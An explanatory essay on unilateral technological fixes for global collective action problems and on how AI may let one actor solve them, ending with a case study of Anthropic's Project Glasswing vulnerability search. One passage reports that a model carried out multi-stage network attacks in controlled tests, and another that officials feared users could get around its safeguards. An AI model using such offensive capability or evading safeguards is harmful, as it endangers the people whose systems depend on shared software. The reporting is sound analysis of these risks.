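# Unilateral Technological Fixes for Coordination Problems by Actors Empowered by AI

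## Collective action problems and what one actor can solve alone

A unilateral technological fix is a technical measure that one actor, such as a government or a company, deploys alone to solve a problem that would otherwise require many actors to cooperate. Economists have studied the idea mainly in climate policy. Advanced AI makes it more broadly relevant, because AI may make powerful technologies cheap enough for one actor to develop and use.

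Climate change is a collective action problem. David Keith and Peter Irvine, in the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Governance of the Deployment of Solar Geoengineering* (2018), note that the climate stabilises only when the world's net emissions fall to zero. No country can achieve that alone, and every country that cuts its emissions bears a cost while the whole world shares the benefit.

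One actor can protect everybody from an asteroid on course for Earth by hitting it early enough with a spacecraft, without anyone else's consent or help. NASA tried the method in 2022, when its DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and cut the time it takes to complete an orbit from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes. The Planetary Society's *DART, NASA's test to stop an asteroid from hitting Earth* gives the project's cost as $324.5 million, which a single space agency can afford.

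Some technologies could turn a problem like emissions, which requires many actors to cooperate, into one like an asteroid, which a single actor could deflect alone. When that can work depends partly on why the emissions problem is hard.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that people can use without diminishing it and that nobody can stop others from using. The classic example, given in Kerry Whiteside's (2009) review of *Why Cooperate?*, economist Scott Barrett's book on global public goods, is a lighthouse, whose light serves every passing ship whether or not the ship's owner helped pay for it. A stable climate and protection from asteroids are public goods for the whole world. A free rider is an actor that enjoys a public good without paying for it. Because everyone can choose to free ride, too little of the good gets supplied.

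An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Two countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 units and benefits each country by 2 units, because they share one climate.

| | Country B cuts | Country B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A cuts** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **Country A does not cut** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

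If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A loses 1 by cutting and nothing by not cutting. So A does better by not cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Neither cuts, and both get 0 when each could have had 1. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma. It is the simplest case of a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

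The same trap exists for any number of countries. Suppose a cut costs the country that makes it *c* and brings a benefit of *b* to each of *N* countries. When *b* < *c* < *Nb*, the cut's total benefit exceeds its cost, but free riding blocks it because the cut costs that country more than it gains.

A state can solve collective action problems within its borders by taxing people and fining polluters. No world government can do this to states, so Barrett concludes in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that international arrangements must enforce themselves. Arrangements between two countries often can. For example, the United States and Canada can agree that each will clean up the Great Lakes only while the other does, and the threat to resume polluting is credible. The threat is weaker in a climate agreement among many countries, because those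 that stop cutting emissions to punish one defector also damage their own climate. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, other countries went ahead without it.

The payoffs are different in the asteroid case. Deflection costs 3 and is worth 10 to each country, and one deflection is enough. If B does nothing, A gets 7 by acting and 0 by waiting, so A acts. A would still prefer that B paid, because A would then get the full 10. Each country therefore still has a reason to free ride, but the asteroid could stay on its course only if both held out for the other to pay.

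### Five classes of global public good

Economists long assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that it may instead equal the smallest or largest contribution. Barrett built on this in *Why Cooperate?* and identified five classes of public goods, which the research group AI Impacts (2016) later applied to AI.

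| Class | Supply depends on | Example | What decides whether the world gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The one largest effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Whether one country or a small group gains more than the whole cost |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease | Whether every country is willing and able to do its part |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Cutting emissions | Whether an agreement can make joining and complying worthwhile |
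| Mutual restraint | Every relevant actor refraining | Not using nuclear weapons | Whether norms, treaties or fear of retaliation outweigh the gain from breaking ranks |
| Coordination | Everyone doing the same thing | A common language for air traffic control | Whether enough countries adopt the same standard |

According to Barrett, somebody will probably supply an all-or-nothing single best effort good if *B*₁ > *C*, where *B*₁ is the benefit to the country that gains most and *C* is the cost. Polio vaccines met this condition because the benefit to the United States alone justified the research. An American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for it, and the whole world now uses the result. Vaccines for tropical diseases mostly fail the condition because the countries that would gain most are poor. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors with both the means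 and the motive to supply a good whatever others do. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest that great powers might play this part in AI safety, but warn that uncoordinated action could also speed up competition between them.

Hirshleifer nonetheless found that underprovision is worse for single best effort goods than for aggregate effort goods. This is compatible with Barrett's condition, which concerns whether anyone will supply an all-or-nothing good. Hirshleifer's result concerns how much people supply of a good that comes in degrees. The largest contributor stops once its own benefit no longer justifies more effort, and everyone else may contribute nothing. Asteroid defence illustrates both results. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) reports that rich countries have done most of the asteroid tracking, as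 Barrett's condition predicts. Yet astronomers had found only a fraction of the asteroids, and in 2013 one about 20 metres across took them by surprise when it exploded over Russia and injured as many as 1,500 people.

Weakest link goods are hard to provide for a different reason, which is that one failure undoes everyone's work. Eradicating smallpox took about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. But some poor countries lacked the means, and others had to help them. The campaign nearly failed even with such favourable economics.

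Aggregate effort goods depend most on the design of agreements. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 it also compensated developing countries for the cost of joining. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalties. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in another review of *Why Cooperate?*, thinks that Barrett attributes too much of the difference in their results to treaty design, because the ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels at the time did not. If Anomaly is right, the most successful environmental treaty on record succeeded partly because technology had already made cooperation cheaper, though countries still had to cooperate.

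### How a technology changes a problem's class

The class of a public good depends as much on how it is supplied as on the good itself, and a new technology can add another way to supply it, possibly one in a different class. In the 2006 chapter, Barrett instead treated the nature of a public good as fixed and looked to institutions to improve the incentives.

Solar geoengineering, the clearest case, means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight, here mainly by injecting particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 lowered the Earth's surface temperature by about 0.5 °C in the following year. Barrett (2008) argued in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* that the technology gives countries entirely different incentives. Limiting temperature by cutting emissions depends on the combined efforts of many countries,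 whereas reflecting sunlight is one large project with which a single country could offset its own warming effect and everybody else's.

Whether *B*₁ > *C* holds then depends on the estimates. Barrett cites an estimate from 2000 that climate change would cost the United States about $82 billion in present value, or about $2.5 billion a year at an interest rate of 3 percent. One estimate of the cost of offsetting the warming was $1 billion a year, and an older one was $8 billion. On this damage estimate, the United States would gain by acting alone at the lower cost but would need partners at the higher one. A group of countries whose combined benefit exceeds the cost could still go ahead, but they would have to coordinate because no member would start by itself. These numbers are too old to settle the matter, but they show that the class of a problem can depend on cost. A single project that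 only a coalition would undertake can become worthwhile for one country when its cost falls, whereas emissions cuts would not have become a one-country project by getting somewhat cheaper.

Reflecting sunlight is also only a partial substitute for cutting emissions. One country can cool the planet this way, but the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so the oceans keep becoming more acidic.

Technology can also turn a problem into a coordination problem. In the 2006 chapter, Barrett suggested that climate treaties might do better to promote new technologies than to set emission limits. Some technologies become more attractive as more countries adopt them, and once enough have done so, the rest adopt them out of self-interest, without enforcement. This approach still requires action by many countries.

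Other classes of collective action problem are harder for one actor to solve alone. One laboratory can invent a vaccine, but eradicating the disease still requires every country that has it to use the vaccine. Similarly, preventing antibiotic resistance is a weakest-link good, because careless prescribing anywhere can breed resistant bacteria that spread everywhere. One company can get around the problem with a new antibiotic, but only until bacteria develop resistance to that drug too.

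Mutual restraint is the hardest kind of problem for one actor to solve alone. If nine states refrain from using nuclear weapons and a tenth does not, the nine cannot make up for it. A technology that makes the forbidden act easier increases the number of actors who must hold back. The main exception would be a defence so effective that actors no longer gained from the forbidden act. AI Impacts found the same obstacle when it applied Barrett's classes to AI far more capable than humans. Working out how to make such a system safe looks like a single best effort good, but persuading the country that builds it to share the benefits and avoiding a race to build it first both require mutual restraint.

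A technology that removes free riding can create a new need for restraint. In a short paper for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, Barrett observed that every state would like to be free to use solar geoengineering but does not want other states to have the same freedom. Barrett thought a state was unlikely to act alone because he expected other countries to respond with trade sanctions, military action, technical countermeasures or offers of aid. This view is more cautious than that of the 2008 paper, which described unilateral use as a serious danger. The physics and the costs had not changed much in the ten years between the papers, but the later one gives far more weight to how other states would respond.

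### What counts as a unilateral fix

A unilateral fix is a technical measure that one actor deploys, without the agreement of those affected, to solve a problem that would otherwise need cooperation. It is a type of technological fix, the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for using technology to solve a social problem with little change in people's behaviour. The definition excludes asteroid deflection, which never needed cooperation, and the invention of a vaccine, which other countries remain free to refuse.

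It also leaves out several other things that an actor can do alone. A country that cuts its own emissions in the hope that others will follow is leading by example, and the outcome still depends on them. Trade may even undermine its effort, because higher costs at home push production abroad and raise emissions there, an effect that economists call leakage. Enforcing an agreement, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions, puts pressure on outsiders to join a scheme that many governments negotiated together. Coercion, such as a threat of military force, changes what others do without any such agreement. All of these depend on how other people behave, whereas a unilateral fix changes the result directly, without changing their behaviour. That can make it look milder than coercion, although people who dislike a cooler climate have no more chance to opt out of it than people who face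 a threat.

One question about any proposed fix of this kind is whether a single actor can carry it out, since a problem that one effort could solve may still require a very large effort. According to SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, an article on sunlight reflection, only a small set of countries could substantially change the global climate alone, and powerful ones would face significant constraints.

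Free riding leads to too little of a good, but a single actor may supply too much if it can cheaply set the level of something everyone must live with. Economists call such an actor a free driver.

A unilateral fix also raises the question of who is accountable for it. Accountability means having to justify an act to those affected, who can impose consequences or obtain redress. Barrett contrasts two precedents. The governments that paid for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, decided among themselves to run experiments that carried a remote but conceivable risk to the whole planet. When the World Health Organization had to decide whether to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus, it asked all its members, although only the United States and Russia held any. Solar geoengineering in 2008 was more like the collider, since no institution had rules for it. But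 asking everyone does not remove the difficulty. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, writing for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, points out that a decision against geoengineering would also affect the entire globe, and that its opponents have no obviously better right than its supporters to decide for everyone else.

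## How AI could lower the number of actors a solution needs

Under Barrett's condition, a country needs partners when a project costs more than the country would gain from it. AI could remove that need by making the project cheaper. It could also let one actor do without the employees, allies and long negotiations that large projects have usually required.

### Research and labour

A single actor cannot complete some projects because nobody yet knows how to do them, and finding out takes years of skilled work. In a few fields, AI already does a large part of that work. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match one year of its output. The comparison slightly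 favors AlphaFold, because laboratory work also reveals protein properties that AlphaFold does not predict but that matter for drug design.

AI has also become much cheaper to use. In late 2022 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments that companies bill by. By early 2025 a faster and better model cost about $0.04, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

Individuals have begun to use such models on problems that affect many other people. In October 2026 OpenAI credited a security researcher with using its model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, before attackers found it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the security company Wiz called it the most severe flaw yet found with AI. The people who run affected versions of PHP still have to install the patch, so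 the researcher replaced only part of the collective effort. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing shared software, addresses the same kind of problem on a larger scale.

Bigger claims about cheap design deserve more suspicion. Google reported that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had built an operating system for $916. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned this claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and argued for independent evaluation.

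Someone also has to carry out the design, which until now has often taken an enormous organisation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses these figures to argue that small groups with AI workforces could eventually do work on that scale.

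The evidence so far comes from small businesses. Ben Broca founded a company in California in December 2025 to sell AI tools to entrepreneurs. By August 2026 it had 10,000 paying customers, expected revenue of $10 million for the year and had never hired an employee, according to Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026), a Chinese report on one-person companies. AI writes and debugs the company's code, answers its email, signs up customers and issues refunds. The report also cites figures from the payments company Stripe showing that the number of one-person businesses on its platform with more than $1 million in annual revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the number with more than $10 million nearly tripled. In November, International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) described entrepreneurs who use AI teams for tasks ranging from writing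 sales emails to monitoring finances.

These cases establish that some work that recently required a staff no longer does. But the Stripe figures do not separate the effect of AI from other reasons for growth, and Broca sells software to people who choose to buy it, which is very different from supplying a public good to the whole world.

### Speed and consent

Governments negotiate at the pace of meetings, elections and legal notice periods. If technology speeds up and these processes don't, the effect is the same as slowing governments down. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. They illustrate it by imagining the last hundred years at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. In another version, technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is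 awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

If AI shortened the development of a technology from decades to a year or two, one actor could have a working system while other governments were still deciding what to negotiate about. Institutions can be slow even when everybody wants them to hurry. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have contributed to the delay. An international agreement on a new technology would normally take far longer than a month. Waiting for other governments would also become riskier if a rival might deploy its own system first.

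Large organisations also slow their leaders down because, as 80,000 Hours observes, anyone who needs a big human team has to convince its members that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Employees can refuse, resign or warn outsiders. Partners have similar power, since a government that depends on another country's money or airbases has to consider that country's wishes. AI workers would remove much of this need for consent. Broca, who enjoys deciding everything alone, told an interviewer that compromise only leads to mediocre results. That preference is a matter of taste in a software company, but in a project that affects the whole planet, having to win people over may be one of the few checks on whoever runs it. This is why the concentration of power worries 80,000 Hours.

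An actor that rents its AI would still depend on the supplier, which could cut off access if it objected to what the actor was doing. Only an actor with its own models and data centres would avoid this dependence, and few have both.

### The smallest coalition that can pay

In a simple model, the cost of a solution determines how many actors it needs. Suppose a public good costs *c* in total and each actor values it at *b*. A coalition of *k* actors gains *kb*, so it can cover the cost if *kb* is at least *c*. The smallest such coalition has *c*/*b* members, rounded up. The table uses invented figures, with *b* = 20.

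| Total cost *c* | Smallest coalition | Each member pays | Each member's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 actors | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 actors | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 1 actor | 15 | 5 |

At a cost of 100, the five members only break even, so they would need a sixth to make the effort worthwhile. The calculation does not include the total number of actors who benefit, so the smallest coalition stays the same size whether ten countries or two hundred enjoy the good. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Hardin*, the political scientist Russell Hardin made this point against Mancur Olson in 1982, arguing that a group of any size is privileged, in Olson's sense, when *k* is 1.

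An agreement among three actors is easier to reach than one among five, but it still has to be negotiated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a subgroup that could profitably pay for everyone has its own collective action problem, since each member would rather be in the majority that pays nothing. An actor willing to go ahead avoids this problem only when *c* falls below *b*. If the cost falls from 100 to 25, two actors still have to negotiate, but a further fall to 19 makes the negotiation unnecessary.

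Faster technology favours a single actor only where the project is already cheap enough for one. Elsewhere, it may leave coalitions too little time to agree. If three actors must share a cost of 50 and the opportunity passes before they can agree, nobody supplies the good.

Real actors also value things differently. The smallest coalition that could pay for a good is made up of the actors who gain the most from it, just enough of them that their combined benefits cover its cost. If the good costs 50, an actor that values it at 60 would pay for it alone, even if everyone else valued it at 20.

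### Why an able actor may not act

An actor that would gain from supplying the good alone may still hope that somebody else will. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game. Each of *n* players decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. If at least one player volunteers, everyone gets the benefit *b*, and each volunteer gives up *c*, which is less than *b*. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing.

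Unlike in the prisoners' dilemma, a player's best choice depends on what the others do. A player should volunteer only if nobody else will. The game has *n* stable outcomes, each with exactly one volunteer. But identical players who cannot communicate cannot settle who that should be, so game theorists also look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which every player volunteers with the same probability *p*.

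Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the reasoning. A player who volunteers gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who holds back gets *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 players hold back too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Players will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them:

*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)]

Subtracting *b* from both sides and dividing by −*b* gives

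(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*

so each player holds back with probability

1 − *p* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

The good goes unsupplied when all *n* players hold back, and the probability of that is

(1 − *p*)^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

With ten actors, *b* = 20 and *c* = 15, each actor would gain 5 by acting alone. Yet each volunteers only about 3 percent of the time, and the formula puts the probability that nobody volunteers at 0.75^(10/9), or about 73 percent. If exactly one actor volunteered, the ten would gain 185 in total (ten benefits of 20 minus one cost of 15), but in the symmetric equilibrium their expected total gain is only 50.

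More actors make failure more likely, though not by much. With the same cost and benefit, two actors fail 56 percent of the time, and the failure rate never exceeds 75 percent, however many actors there are. Cost has a far stronger effect. If it falls from 15 to 2, ten actors fail only about 8 percent of the time. So AI that makes a fix barely worthwhile for one actor may achieve little, whereas AI that cuts the cost to almost nothing would probably lead somebody to act.

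People in experiments volunteer more than the equilibrium implies. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. The benefit was €10 and volunteering cost €5 or €8. At the higher cost, the formula implies that 79 percent of the groups of 15 should have had no volunteer, but all six had at least one, because 11 percent of the players volunteered instead of the expected 1.6 percent. The groups of three did worse at that cost, and only 41 percent of them had a volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, where individuals usually volunteer less as groups grow, but experiments typically fail to find that the group as a whole does worse.

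The 73 percent figure is not a forecast, because ten euros is a small stake and governments and companies can talk to each other and watch who is preparing to act. But being able to watch the others also gives everyone a reason to wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for someone to volunteer. About 84 percent of the groups succeeded, but in two thirds of those cases the volunteer acted only in the last moments.

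The actor with the best technology will not necessarily act first. Myatt and Wallace's *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* studies players with different costs who keep revising their choices, and finds that a relatively high-cost player can end up as the volunteer if its behaviour is stable enough. So the country or company that AI enables to act at the lowest cost might wait while a less capable one acts.

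### Factories, field trials and permission

AI lowers the cost of research and planning more than the cost of factories, energy, field trials or legal permission. Whether it can reduce the smallest coalition to one actor therefore depends on how much of a project's cost is research and planning. Suppose again that *b* = 20 and the project costs 100. If research and planning account for 90 and AI makes them ten times cheaper, the total falls to 19 and one actor can pay. If they account for only 40, the remaining 60 still requires three actors, even if AI makes research and planning free.

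In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that these other costs will determine how quickly AI has an effect. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and hold its effects back. In medicine, their main example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and risks to patients. They want to ease this bottleneck by reforming the trials, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

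Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI will make every kind of thinking plentiful. AI has progressed fastest on tasks where a computer or an expert can easily check the answer. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A fix for a global problem is likely to raise many open-ended questions, such as which side effects to look for.

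Part of this case applies less to a unilateral fix than to a new drug. Drugs reach patients only if regulators license them and doctors prescribe them. A unilateral actor imposes its measure without waiting for anyone to adopt it, and if the actor is a government, it can give itself permission. But the actor still has to find out whether the measure works and build whatever it requires.

The opposing case begins with the quantity of AI labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They expect AI research effort, once it equals the human total, to grow at least fivefold a year for a decade, even if companies can no longer train models on more computing power. Their model accounts for diminishing returns, since researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and easy discoveries come first. In this model, research effort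 would have to grow about 600-fold to fit a hundred years of technological progress into ten. Fivefold annual growth would multiply it by about ten million over the same period.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow this down, but argue that AI could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most useful experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and draw more from existing data. To allow roughly for physical limits, they raise the required growth in research effort tenfold, which still leaves a wide margin. But in a footnote they try a version of the model in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel, and concede that the case for a tenfold acceleration is then no longer clear.

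MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields need not hold back the average rate of progress, since great advances in mathematics and computing could make up for a standstill in medicine. That may be true of progress as a whole, but it does not help an actor that needs one particular technology, such as a vaccine. They list drug development among the fields that AI would speed up least.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that automation could overcome the shortage of factories. Once robots can do nearly all skilled manual work, they could build more robots, factories and power plants, and industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. Growth would be slower at first, because people would have to help build the first robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect regulation to loosen, because the gains to a country that allowed such growth would be obvious, and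 only a few countries would need to allow it. If they are right, the physical part of a project's cost would also fall, though later than the rest.

Recent forecasts suggest that the first part of this process may be close. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect that, unless the industry deliberately slows down, 2027 will probably be the year when AI systems become so good at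 research that a company would rather keep them than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

METR's estimate is direct evidence of faster AI research, which is mostly software work. It provides little evidence about how fast anyone can build an aircraft or complete a field trial. So for the next few years, the projects that one actor is most likely to become able to do alone are those that consist almost entirely of thinking and programming.

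### One leader or many

The number of actors who could carry out a fix alone depends on who has the AI. In principle, it is the number whose own benefit from the fix exceeds their own cost. If a single developer keeps the best systems to itself, costs fall only for that developer and whoever it chooses to help, so the number may be one. If everyone has similar systems, the number could be large.

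A lead could last because AI can help to develop better AI. 80,000 Hours describes how the first project to automate its research might pull far ahead and stay there. Developers also hold some models back from the public, so the gap may be larger than the models on sale suggest. But leads can be short. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model too. Open models may also narrow the gap. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights, which would let anyone with enough hardware run the model. AI Forecast Ledger reports that it scored 55 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 53. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable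 models to remain widely available.

With one leader, the volunteer's dilemma disappears because the leader has nobody to wait for. It supplies the good only if its own benefit exceeds the burden of acting, so the rest of the world depends on the leader's interests being similar to its own. With many capable actors, each may wait for the others if acting is burdensome. If acting is easy, somebody probably will act, and the chance that someone acts by mistake grows with the number of actors judging for themselves.

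Widely available AI would add many more potential unilateral actors in software than in projects that need large amounts of equipment. A million people with the same model could all search for flaws in shared software, but only those with suitable aircraft, or the money to build them, could put particles into the stratosphere.

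## One company's AI and the security of shared software

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which it was using an unreleased model to find security flaws in software that much of the world depends on. The project is the closest thing so far to a unilateral fix made possible by AI. It is only a partial case, because Anthropic could find flaws by itself but needed other people to repair them and install the repairs.

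### Code that everyone uses and few people check

Companies and governments build many of their systems from open-source software, which anyone may use, copy and inspect. Such code is a public good, so its users can leave checking it for flaws to others, often volunteers. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the policy institute IAPS warned that automated attacks would exploit "years of underinvestment in security" and urged governments to fund the search for flaws in open-source code.

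One weak component can expose every system that contains it, which makes security partly a weakest-link good. For example, billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the company's model found a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let a criminal convincingly imitate a bank's website.

### Who got the model, and who took it away

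Anthropic published the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on April 7. Over the previous few weeks, its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

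Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because attackers could use the same skill. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed the danger in controlled tests. When researchers instructed the model to attack vulnerable networks and gave it access to them, it carried out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days.

So Anthropic chose who could use the model. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The total, at most $104 million, is less than a third of what NASA's asteroid test cost.

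By May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 91 percent of those they checked as real flaws, but only 62 percent as high or critical.

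Access widened quickly in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it launched Claude Mythos 5 and a related model for general use, Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

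On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching the models off for all customers. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". It withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 was available again worldwide by July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

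A company can therefore act without other companies' agreement, but it still needs its government to allow it. Three days after the launch, one government department overruled Anthropic's decision about access, and customers in other countries had no say in either decision.

In October Anthropic replaced its hand-picked list with a programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members moved into one of these levels.

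### How much depended on the model

In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separately assessed Mythos’ skill at finding flaws and at exploiting them, which means working out how to use a known flaw to make a program do something it should not.

Epoch AI found a jump in AI models' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this ability, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

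The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure because no available test was difficult enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had made public. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

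Results from curl, a widely used library that other AI tools had already searched, support this explanation. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the project's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla's results suggest otherwise. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model, although the two searches may have differed in effort. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

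The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejecting outright the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. One heavily checked library is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Still, if money and organisation contributed as much as the model did, many other actors could have started a similar project. OpenAI soon did, and has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for defenders with few resources.

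### Finding outpaced fixing

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) shared the May figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the current version of Anthropic's page (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
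| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Part of the gap exists because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and because many of the reports were recent. But by November, maintainers had had more than five months to fix the first 1,596 reported flaws. Even if all 629 known patches were for flaws in that group, about 60 percent of the group would still have had no known patch.

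According to Anthropic's May update, several maintainers told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI. Outside firms check some of Anthropic's findings first, and by November they had confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed. But maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without this check, in some cases because they had asked for them, and had to sort the real flaws from the false ones themselves.

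AI helped most at companies that already paid staff to act on its findings, and they patched flaws faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of confidential reporting.

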